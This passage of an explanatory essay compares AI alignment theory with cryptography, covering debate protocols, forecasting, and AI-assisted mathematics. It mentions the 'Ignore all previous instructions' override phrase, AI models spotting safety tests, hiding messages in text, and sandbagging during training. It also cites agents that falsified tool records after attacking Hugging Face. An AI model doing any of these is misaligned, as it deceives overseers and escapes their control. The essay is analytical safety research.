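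### Agree on what counts as a break

The 2026 access-control games, from researchers at Microsoft and several universities, use cryptographers' definitions more directly. Suppose an assistant gives an unacceptable result for 5% of ordinary requests, and an attacker can raise that to 30%. The attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, because the assistant would have failed 5% of the time anyway.

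The researchers used this definition to prove a theorem about combining two AI systems, one that proposes results and one that accepts or rejects them. If each is secure by its own standard, the combination is secure too. Cryptographers build large protocols out of smaller ones in much the same way.

The definition relies on a function that takes a request, its context and the result, and returns whether the result is acceptable. The researchers say that nobody can program this function in general. A simple check is enough for the email assistant, but for an assistant that gives medical advice, the function is a placeholder for everything people disagree about. The definition is also too new to be as stable as definitions of secrecy, which have been through decades of use and comparison with rivals.

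### Checking a long argument at one point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Debate borrows from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024. The right number is 172, but the judge only has time to do a few sums and test whether one number is prime.

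1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are 97 primes below 512 and 76 above.
2. The judge checks that these add up to 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob, who has counted, disputes the upper half, which has only 75.
3. Alice splits the upper half in the same way, and Bob again disputes a part where her count is wrong.
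4. After ten splits, only one number is left. Alice may now have to claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, and she loses.

A range of 2^100 numbers would need only 100 splits. The argument works like a reduction, because to defend a false total, Alice must also defend a false claim about a single number.

Irving and his co-authors prove that with perfect debaters, this kind of judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees only one AI's answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

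The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge gets the last step right. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they say experiments must test. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels. But the debaters had to show real pixels, which made lying much harder than it would be in words.

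*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the reasoning takes, even if the liar has no limit. In one version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can also question copies of each other that haven't seen the debate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

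Another version allows for people answering the same question differently. Alice might say that three quarters of people would find a methodological flaw in a certain study. If Bob disagrees, the judge asks a sample of people. This version needs a further assumption, because many tiny changes in people's answers could add up to a different conclusion. The judge needs on the order of K² human judgments, where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such changes.

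That number can be constant and still large. With K = 1, the protocol has the judge collect nearly 20 million judgments on the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The 2023 theorems also cover only arguments that people could check in full given enough time, so they reduce the work of checking but don't extend what people can understand.

### When neither side can find the flaw

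A liar can exploit the fact that it's possible to know an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

Alice divides the number's possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. RSA relies on the same difficulty to protect honest users, but here it helps Alice hide her lie.

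Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also came up in practice in 2020, when Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
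2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left. Alice gains points if Bob's estimates prove inconsistent or wrong in the direction she named.

Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. Alice can't do better than picking a subclaim at random. The one she picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.01. If she uses the same trick on that subclaim, the next error will be about 0.0001. Her score depends on the size of Bob's error, so lying raises it very little.

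For a debate with d levels, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where ρ measures how fragile her argument is. If she gives the right answer to only a share c of questions, Bob can hold her average score to at most

c/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob can make η smaller by using more computation, but halving it takes about four times as much. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice scores at least 0.0039, while an Alice who is right 90% of the time scores at most 0.0035 plus η. Bob therefore has to get η below about 0.0004 before training can reliably favour honesty.

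The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and 10^90 for 100, so the protocol is only practical if Alice divides each claim into a few parts. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no efficient way to find one. Similarly, Shannon's 1948 proof showed that good codes exist but gave coding theorists no efficient way to construct them.

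### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An argument has fragility ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug. Seventeen would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one mistake is enough, so ρ is 50. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 for the first argument and 125,000 for the second.

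The protocol rejects very fragile arguments even when they are correct. This is reasonable for medical evidence, but a mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical claims to proof-checking software and use debate for the rest.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler rule. He can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, using suitable weights, and disputes it. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the ones she counted must be misreported, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a lie. With three levels of subclaims, his chance of picking a lie at every level is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times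 would catch her about 99% of the time.

This guarantee holds for each question, while the 2025 one holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for these problems can do much better as long as theorists treat human judgment as a black box, assuming nothing about how people reach their answers.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, so they return to a single prover. Other researchers have proved that this can't work for every computation that depends on human judgment, since some conclusions change if even one answer is wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore consider conclusions that stay the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. If a conclusion holds even with errors in 1% of the answers,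 a few hundred spot checks will usually be enough.

Researchers working on debate and on single-prover proofs have come to rely on closely related assumptions. Li and colleagues show that, for a single step of an argument, the condition in *How to Avoid Debate* is a special case of theirs. This is a little like the agreement between rival definitions of secrecy, and it is a good sign for the mathematics. But the agreement only covers when people can check an answer, not what they should want from an AI.

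Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions less fragile by asking several people and taking the majority answer, as in a repetition code. That helps if people make independent mistakes, but not if they share a misconception. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, warns that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. Engineers could measure clustered errors on a channel, but measuring people's shared errors requires right answers to compare with, and nobody has those for the questions on which people need debate.

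Instead of a specification of good behaviour, debate therefore relies mainly on the assumption that people can judge the smallest questions well enough. It also assumes that training will find the strategies in the theorems. The theorems don't show that an AI that gives correct answers also has acceptable goals.

Experiments give only modest support for debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) covers questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the training improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. The review also reports that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly.

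Debates between people have also had mixed results. An earlier experiment with story questions found no significant benefit, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a benefit when the judge couldn't read the story, could ask questions, and decided when to end the debate. In these experiments, the judges lacked evidence that the debaters had. The problem with very capable AI is closer to that of a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

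In October 2026, Li and colleagues still cited studies from 2023 and 2024 as the main experiments on debate. The closest thing to large-scale use they mention is a training method for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### Turning gaps into problems for outsiders

UK AISI has tried to make this kind of work easier for other theorists to join. Its alignment team sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for gaps in it. The team then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem that a specialist could solve without first learning all of alignment. Rando and colleagues also favour formal subproblems.

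For debate, a developer would have to defend four claims.

1. Training has taught the AIs to play the game well.
2. Playing well means giving correct answers.
3. The AIs will behave similarly after release.
4. Being correct most of the time is safe enough.

The theorems mainly address the second claim. The first could fail if an AI avoided its best moves during training so that training couldn't reinforce them. The fourth is also doubtful. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time still gets 1,000 of every million answers wrong. Random mistakes might be tolerable, but UK AISI points out that an advanced AI might be able to choose which answers to get wrong.

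Complexity theorists can work on reducing how much computation debate requires, or on defining honesty as something weaker than correctness. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks how much information an AI could hide in ordinary-looking text, and whether paraphrasing the text would remove it. A limit on that amount would resemble channel capacity, except that the aim would be to prevent communication.

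A commenter on the research agenda objected that some ideas are too large to formalise before anyone uses them. If "systematic human error" covers every mistake people make, defining it is nearly as hard as alignment. A member of the team replied that theorists could start by assuming only that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. A protocol could then report uncertainty whenever changing those answers would change the result. This leaves less to define, but someone still has to say how large the share is.

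The institute launched a fund for such research, the Alignment Project, in 2025 with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The fund's backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Applications have closed, and another similar round is unlikely in 2026.

By October 2026, theorists had made progress on the debate problems. Li and colleagues' protocol directly improves on the one used in UK AISI's sketch. Chen and colleagues took up the alignment team's requirement that proofs still work when a computation depends on human judgment. This is good evidence that specialists can contribute once somebody has stated a problem precisely. It is weaker evidence that the fund helped, since Li and Xun credited other grants in their earlier work on debate. UK AISI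 said in 2025 that it was far from being able to build safety cases on guarantees like these.

### Open attack before trust

Cryptographers publish their designs and let other people attack them before anyone relies on them. Dai wants alignment researchers to learn this discipline, and it works well for alignment theorems. An early version of the 2025 debate paper had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined fragility using the probability of a subclaim given other subclaims instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers, who are coauthors on the July 2026 version, found and fixed the mistake. That took about a year, compared with fourteen years for OCB2.

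Public attack is a less effective test of AI models than of ciphers. A cipher's designer publishes everything but the key, while developers of leading models often keep the weights and filters private. They can also change the model behind a product without telling anyone. If an attack works in March and fails in April, outsiders may not know whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked that wording. Past failed attacks on AES are still evidence that it is secure because the cipher hasn't changed, but failed attacks on last year's model may be weak evidence that this year's is secure.

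Models with published weights avoid silent changes because anyone can keep a copy. However, anyone can also retrain that copy to remove its safeguards.

Competitions need a way to check the entries, too. Organisers can see whether someone has made a model produce forbidden text, but they would find it much harder to judge a search for a model's hidden goals if nobody knows what those goals are. UK AISI suggests that a red team could train bad goals into a model and then see whether an alignment method removes them. The organisers would then know which goals to look for, but they would have to assume that planted goals behave like ones that arise by accident.

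### Lessons from security's failures

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws more on computer security's failures than on cryptography's successes. It compares safety fine-tuning to an arms race in which developers patch each attack and attackers find a similar one. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Attackers still exploited the underlying weakness after OpenAI introduced a defence.

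A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, which is a security weakness. Programs in older languages such as C have a similar problem, because a mistake can let an attacker's data overwrite the program's memory. Decades of patches didn't end these attacks, but newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them by design. Williams-King and colleagues want AI developers to look for a comparable design change, but the comparison doesn't establish that one exists.

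The designers of internet routing trusted networks to announce routes honestly, so a malicious network can announce false ones and divert traffic. Adding security later has been difficult and expensive. Safety fine-tuning also comes late, after a model has learned most of what it knows, and requests in an unusual language or encoding can get past it.

Some malware checks for signs that it is running on an analyst's simulated computer, such as an unusually small hard drive, and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. An AI that recognizes a safety test could do the same.

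Williams-King and colleagues conclude that developers need formal methods when a failure would be catastrophic. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA got this down to 0.01 for one 400,000-line program, or about four bugs instead of at least 6,000. This cost about $30 million a year. But NASA's engineers could say what each part of the program was supposed to do, and AI developers have no comparable specification.

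## How much the comparison can support a forecast

Alignment researchers can try a habit borrowed from cryptography and drop it if it doesn't help, but they can't test a forecast that way. Someone who predicts that alignment theory will succeed because cryptography did may have to wait decades for the outcome. Until then, the prediction can be judged only by the cases it is based on.

### Choosing the cases

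Alignment theory belongs to several reference classes at once. Like coding theory, it is a mathematical theory of systems that process information. It is also an attempt to make philosophical ideas such as agency precise, and it is safety research on a technology that companies already sell. These classes may have very different success rates, and probability theory does not determine which one a forecast should use.

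Hajek argues that giving up on frequencies doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Philosophers who treat a probability as a degree of belief, or as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, run into their own versions of it. A forecaster who says "30%, in my judgement" still has to choose which past cases to consider.

In an ideal reference class, every possible subgroup would have the same success rate as the whole. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible division. Insurers with millions of records can still get close enough for their purposes. But a historian of science might collect only 40 mathematical research programmes, and sorting them by three yes-or-no features, such as whether failure was easy to recognise, would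 leave an average of five in each group.

### The theories that people don't cite

People cite cryptography and coding theory because both succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often such theories succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians had started 40 comparable programmes whose outcomes were independent. The probability of at least two successes would be almost 100% if each programme had a 50% chance of success, and still 92% if each had only a 10% chance. Knowing only that at least two succeeded therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the higher rate.

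Machine learning offers a less encouraging case. Classical learning theory predicts that large models will overfit, meaning that they will match their training examples but do badly on new data. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, calls the failure of this prediction a central mystery of the early years of deep learning. In the theory's simplest form, a model's extra loss on new data is about

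d / 2n,

where d is the number of weights and n the number of examples. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Suppose a network has 25 million weights and learns from 1.25 million photographs in a thousand categories. The formula gives an extra loss of 10, but guessing at random costs only ln 1000, or about 6.9. The network should therefore do worse than guessing. In practice, networks of about this size label most new photographs correctly.

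The formula assumes far more examples than weights, so it never applied to such networks. The theory was therefore of little use to the engineers building them.

Hoogland works on singular learning theory, which tries to repair the formula. It replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient λ, which is smaller when many settings of the weights work equally well. An idealised learner then favours whichever kind of solution has the lowest value of

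nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's average loss. For example, suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 30. The learner will prefer the simple solution until it has seen about 19,800 examples, and then switch to the complicated one. Hoogland and others check whether real networks behave like this, since the usual training algorithm isn't an idealised learner. The work looks promising, but it is a theory of machines that already existed.

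Computational complexity is a subtler case because the theory is right about the hardest problems, but the ones engineers meet are usually easier. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, lists conditions on true-or-false variables and asks whether any assignment meets them all. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, and nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying them all in the worst case. Yet Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams as saying that people solve SAT "all the time in practice". Engineers rely on this to verify their designs.

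A theorem that no general procedure can certify every AI system may have little bearing on the systems people build. This is little comfort to alignment researchers, though, because they often worry about the rare worst case.

Learning theory and complexity theory have had many successes too. Anyone who cites these two disappointments has also picked them for how they turned out, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate either.

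### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Some researchers use a different reference class. Hoogland compares AI to the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. It also wanted long-term research into how engines behaved at higher pressures and temperatures. By Hoogland's account, thermodynamics and related theories followed some two to five decades later.

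Hoogland matches the practical recommendations with AI designs that are easier to interpret, guardrails, and pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities. Hoogland argues that, in the long run, engineers also need theory to build systems that are safe under extreme conditions.

This history supports doing theory, but not doing it first. Safety valves protected passengers before anyone could explain heat. The theory could also come decades late, because a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby and everyone else could learn from it. Theory-first researchers, by contrast, fear an accident that leaves nobody able to correct the design.

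The economics blogger Nicholas Decker prefers aviation safety as a reference class for alignment. He made the comparison while criticising AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of capability and use it to research alignment before going further. Scott Alexander quotes him on Astral Codex Ten as saying that there is "no grand theory of why airplanes crash". When metal fatigue brings down an aeroplane, regulators require inspections. Engineers also test designs, add redundancy and monitor for problems. If someone invents flying saucers, Decker expects engineers to keep them in the air by the same methods. He thinks alignment will work the same way, and that researchers won't find anything deep without contact with the systems themselves.

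Alexander replies by asking whether these methods would work on Decker, an imagined slave of slow-witted demons who beat him for every mistake and plan to make a million stronger copies of him. Decker behaves well while the demons can punish him, but that tells them little about what the copies will do. Alexander accepts that an AI isn't a person and places it somewhere between a person and an aeroplane. He points to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Some of them falsified the records of the tools they had used, whereas a cracked aeroplane engine doesn't alter the flight recorder. METR detected 96 agents with falsified records.

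This is a strong reply to the claim that inspections and patches will be enough. But Alexander notes that AI companies may stop giving agents impossible tasks, which would be the kind of patch Decker has in mind. Alexander also mentions early research suggesting that cheating learned in such tasks doesn't immediately spread to other settings. And even if patches fail, it doesn't follow that mathematics will do better.

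Steam engines and aeroplanes both count against the view that safety has to wait for theory, but neither can deliberately hide its faults from an inspector. Cryptographers do face opponents who hide, so theorists have a reason to keep cryptography among their comparisons.

### What people conclude from the comparison

Cryptography and coding theory show that mathematical theory can produce guarantees for deployed systems, and some people conclude no more than that. This conclusion holds even though people picked the two fields for their success, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. The bigger problem is that alignment has no agreed specification, so these examples don't show that anyone can state the guarantee it needs.

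The claim that alignment theory will probably succeed has much weaker support. Cryptography and coding theory were chosen for comparison because they succeeded, so they provide little evidence of a high success rate. Alignment also lacks cryptography's large gap between the effort needed to attack and the much smaller effort needed to defend, and many alignment failures are hard to recognise. These are all reasons to expect less success than cryptographers had.

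The historical delays are weak grounds for concluding, as others do, that success will take decades. They had particular causes. Gallager's codes, for instance, were impractical until computers became faster. The delays also come only from theories that eventually worked, which leaves out any that never did. A theory of trained systems that develops slowly has a further problem, because developers may have replaced those systems by the time it is ready.

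The claim that the methods are worth copying holds up best, because it doesn't need a forecast. People can judge the methods by their results in alignment, such as the debate theorem that outside researchers helped to repair. The differences between alignment and the two older fields matter only where a method depends on something alignment lacks, such as the fixed design that makes public attack informative.

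### A forecast with invented numbers

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that theory succeeds half the time in fields where people can check for failure, and a tenth of the time in fields where they can't. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is the checkable kind. The forecast is then

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22,

or 22%. Changing the 30% gives these results:

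| Chance that alignment is the checkable kind | Forecast of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 50% |

Each extra ten percentage points in the left column adds only four points to the forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment failures are checkable and someone who thinks there is a 90% chance would both put the chance of success below half.

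The assumed success rates matter at least as much, and nobody has counted the cases needed to estimate them. If the assumed 50% rate came mostly from famous successes and the true rate was 20%, the forecast would fall from 22% to 13%.

The example also treats alignment as a single problem, though parts of it may be checkable and others not. Suppose a full solution needs both a theory of how to keep agents within their authorised tasks, with a 50% chance of success, and a theory of human values, with a 10% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of getting both is 5%. If the narrower theory alone counts as success, the chance is 50%. The definition of success can therefore change the forecast more than any row of the table.

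Finally, 22% is the chance of succeeding at some point. If a quarter of successful theories mature within ten years, the chance of having a mature theory by then is about 5.5%.

### Whether AI can shorten the wait

It took more than 30 years to get from Shannon's definition of secrecy to one that suited practical ciphers, and 45 years to get from his theorem on codes to turbo codes. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI may miss its target, but theorists who take it seriously have to hope that AI will speed up their own work too.

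There is some evidence that it could. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

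OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

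In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The release also contains only selected successes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Still, outsiders know roughly how many problems the model attempted, which is more than anyone knows about past mathematical research programmes.

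Checking has also become much faster. In September, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need about 132,800 hours to translate a paper of that length into Lean. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since Cook guessed how much harder a research paper is to translate than a textbook, and it leaves out the cost of the computers. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, people would still need about 13,000 hours.

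This kind of help could matter to alignment theorists. A computer check might have exposed the mistakes in OCB2's proof and the debate paper much sooner.

AI systems may also speed up attacks on the assumptions behind proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a restricted form of SAT and which hundreds of papers rely on. Hours later, Anthropic published a separate disproof. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) notes that neither disproof's algorithm makes software faster in practice, and that no independent expert had confirmed either result. When Williams asked OpenAI whether its result endangered encryption, the company was reasonably sure that it didn't. Tamindir also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos developed an attack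 on a simplified version of AES in July.

AI could test cryptographers' hardness assumptions far more quickly than people have. But a mathematical AI can't refute the assumption that people judge the smallest questions in a debate well enough, because that is a claim about people.

### Why faster proofs don't supply definitions

Lean can check a theorist's proof, but not whether the definitions describe what people care about. Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never takes an action its overseer has reported as harmful. An agent that prevents the overseer from reporting anything satisfies this definition. An AI could quickly prove many theorems about agents that meet the definition, and Lean would accept the proofs despite this flaw.

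People also have to compare the Lean version with the written claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution didn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. For fluid equations the mismatch is mostly an inconvenience, because mathematicians already agree on what the problem is. With a theorem about "harm" or "deference", readers might not notice if the code defined the word differently from the paper.

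How much time AI saves therefore depends on how researchers divide their time between definitions and proofs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theory needs 20 years of work on definitions and 10 years on proofs. An AI that proves things a thousand times faster would cut the 10 years to less than four days, but the 20 years of work on definitions would remain. Halving the time spent on definitions would save as much time as making every proof instant.

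The two kinds of work overlap, though. Cryptographers gained confidence in their definitions of secrecy by proving them equivalent, and Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit are different targets. An AI could test many more definitions this way, and it might find the loophole about the overseer before a person did. Such tests would help less with the pharmacy agent's choice, because people disagree about what would count as a flaw there.

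AI might eventually propose good definitions itself, but the evidence so far is mixed. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, although a co-author of the 2019 paper called the result creative. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because they seem too specialised for anyone at the company to have asked. OpenAI hasn't said whether the mathematicians are right.

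We would also have to trust an AI that chooses the definitions more than one that only writes proofs. If the AI had bad goals, Lean would catch a false proof but accept a definition from which the AI had deliberately left something out.
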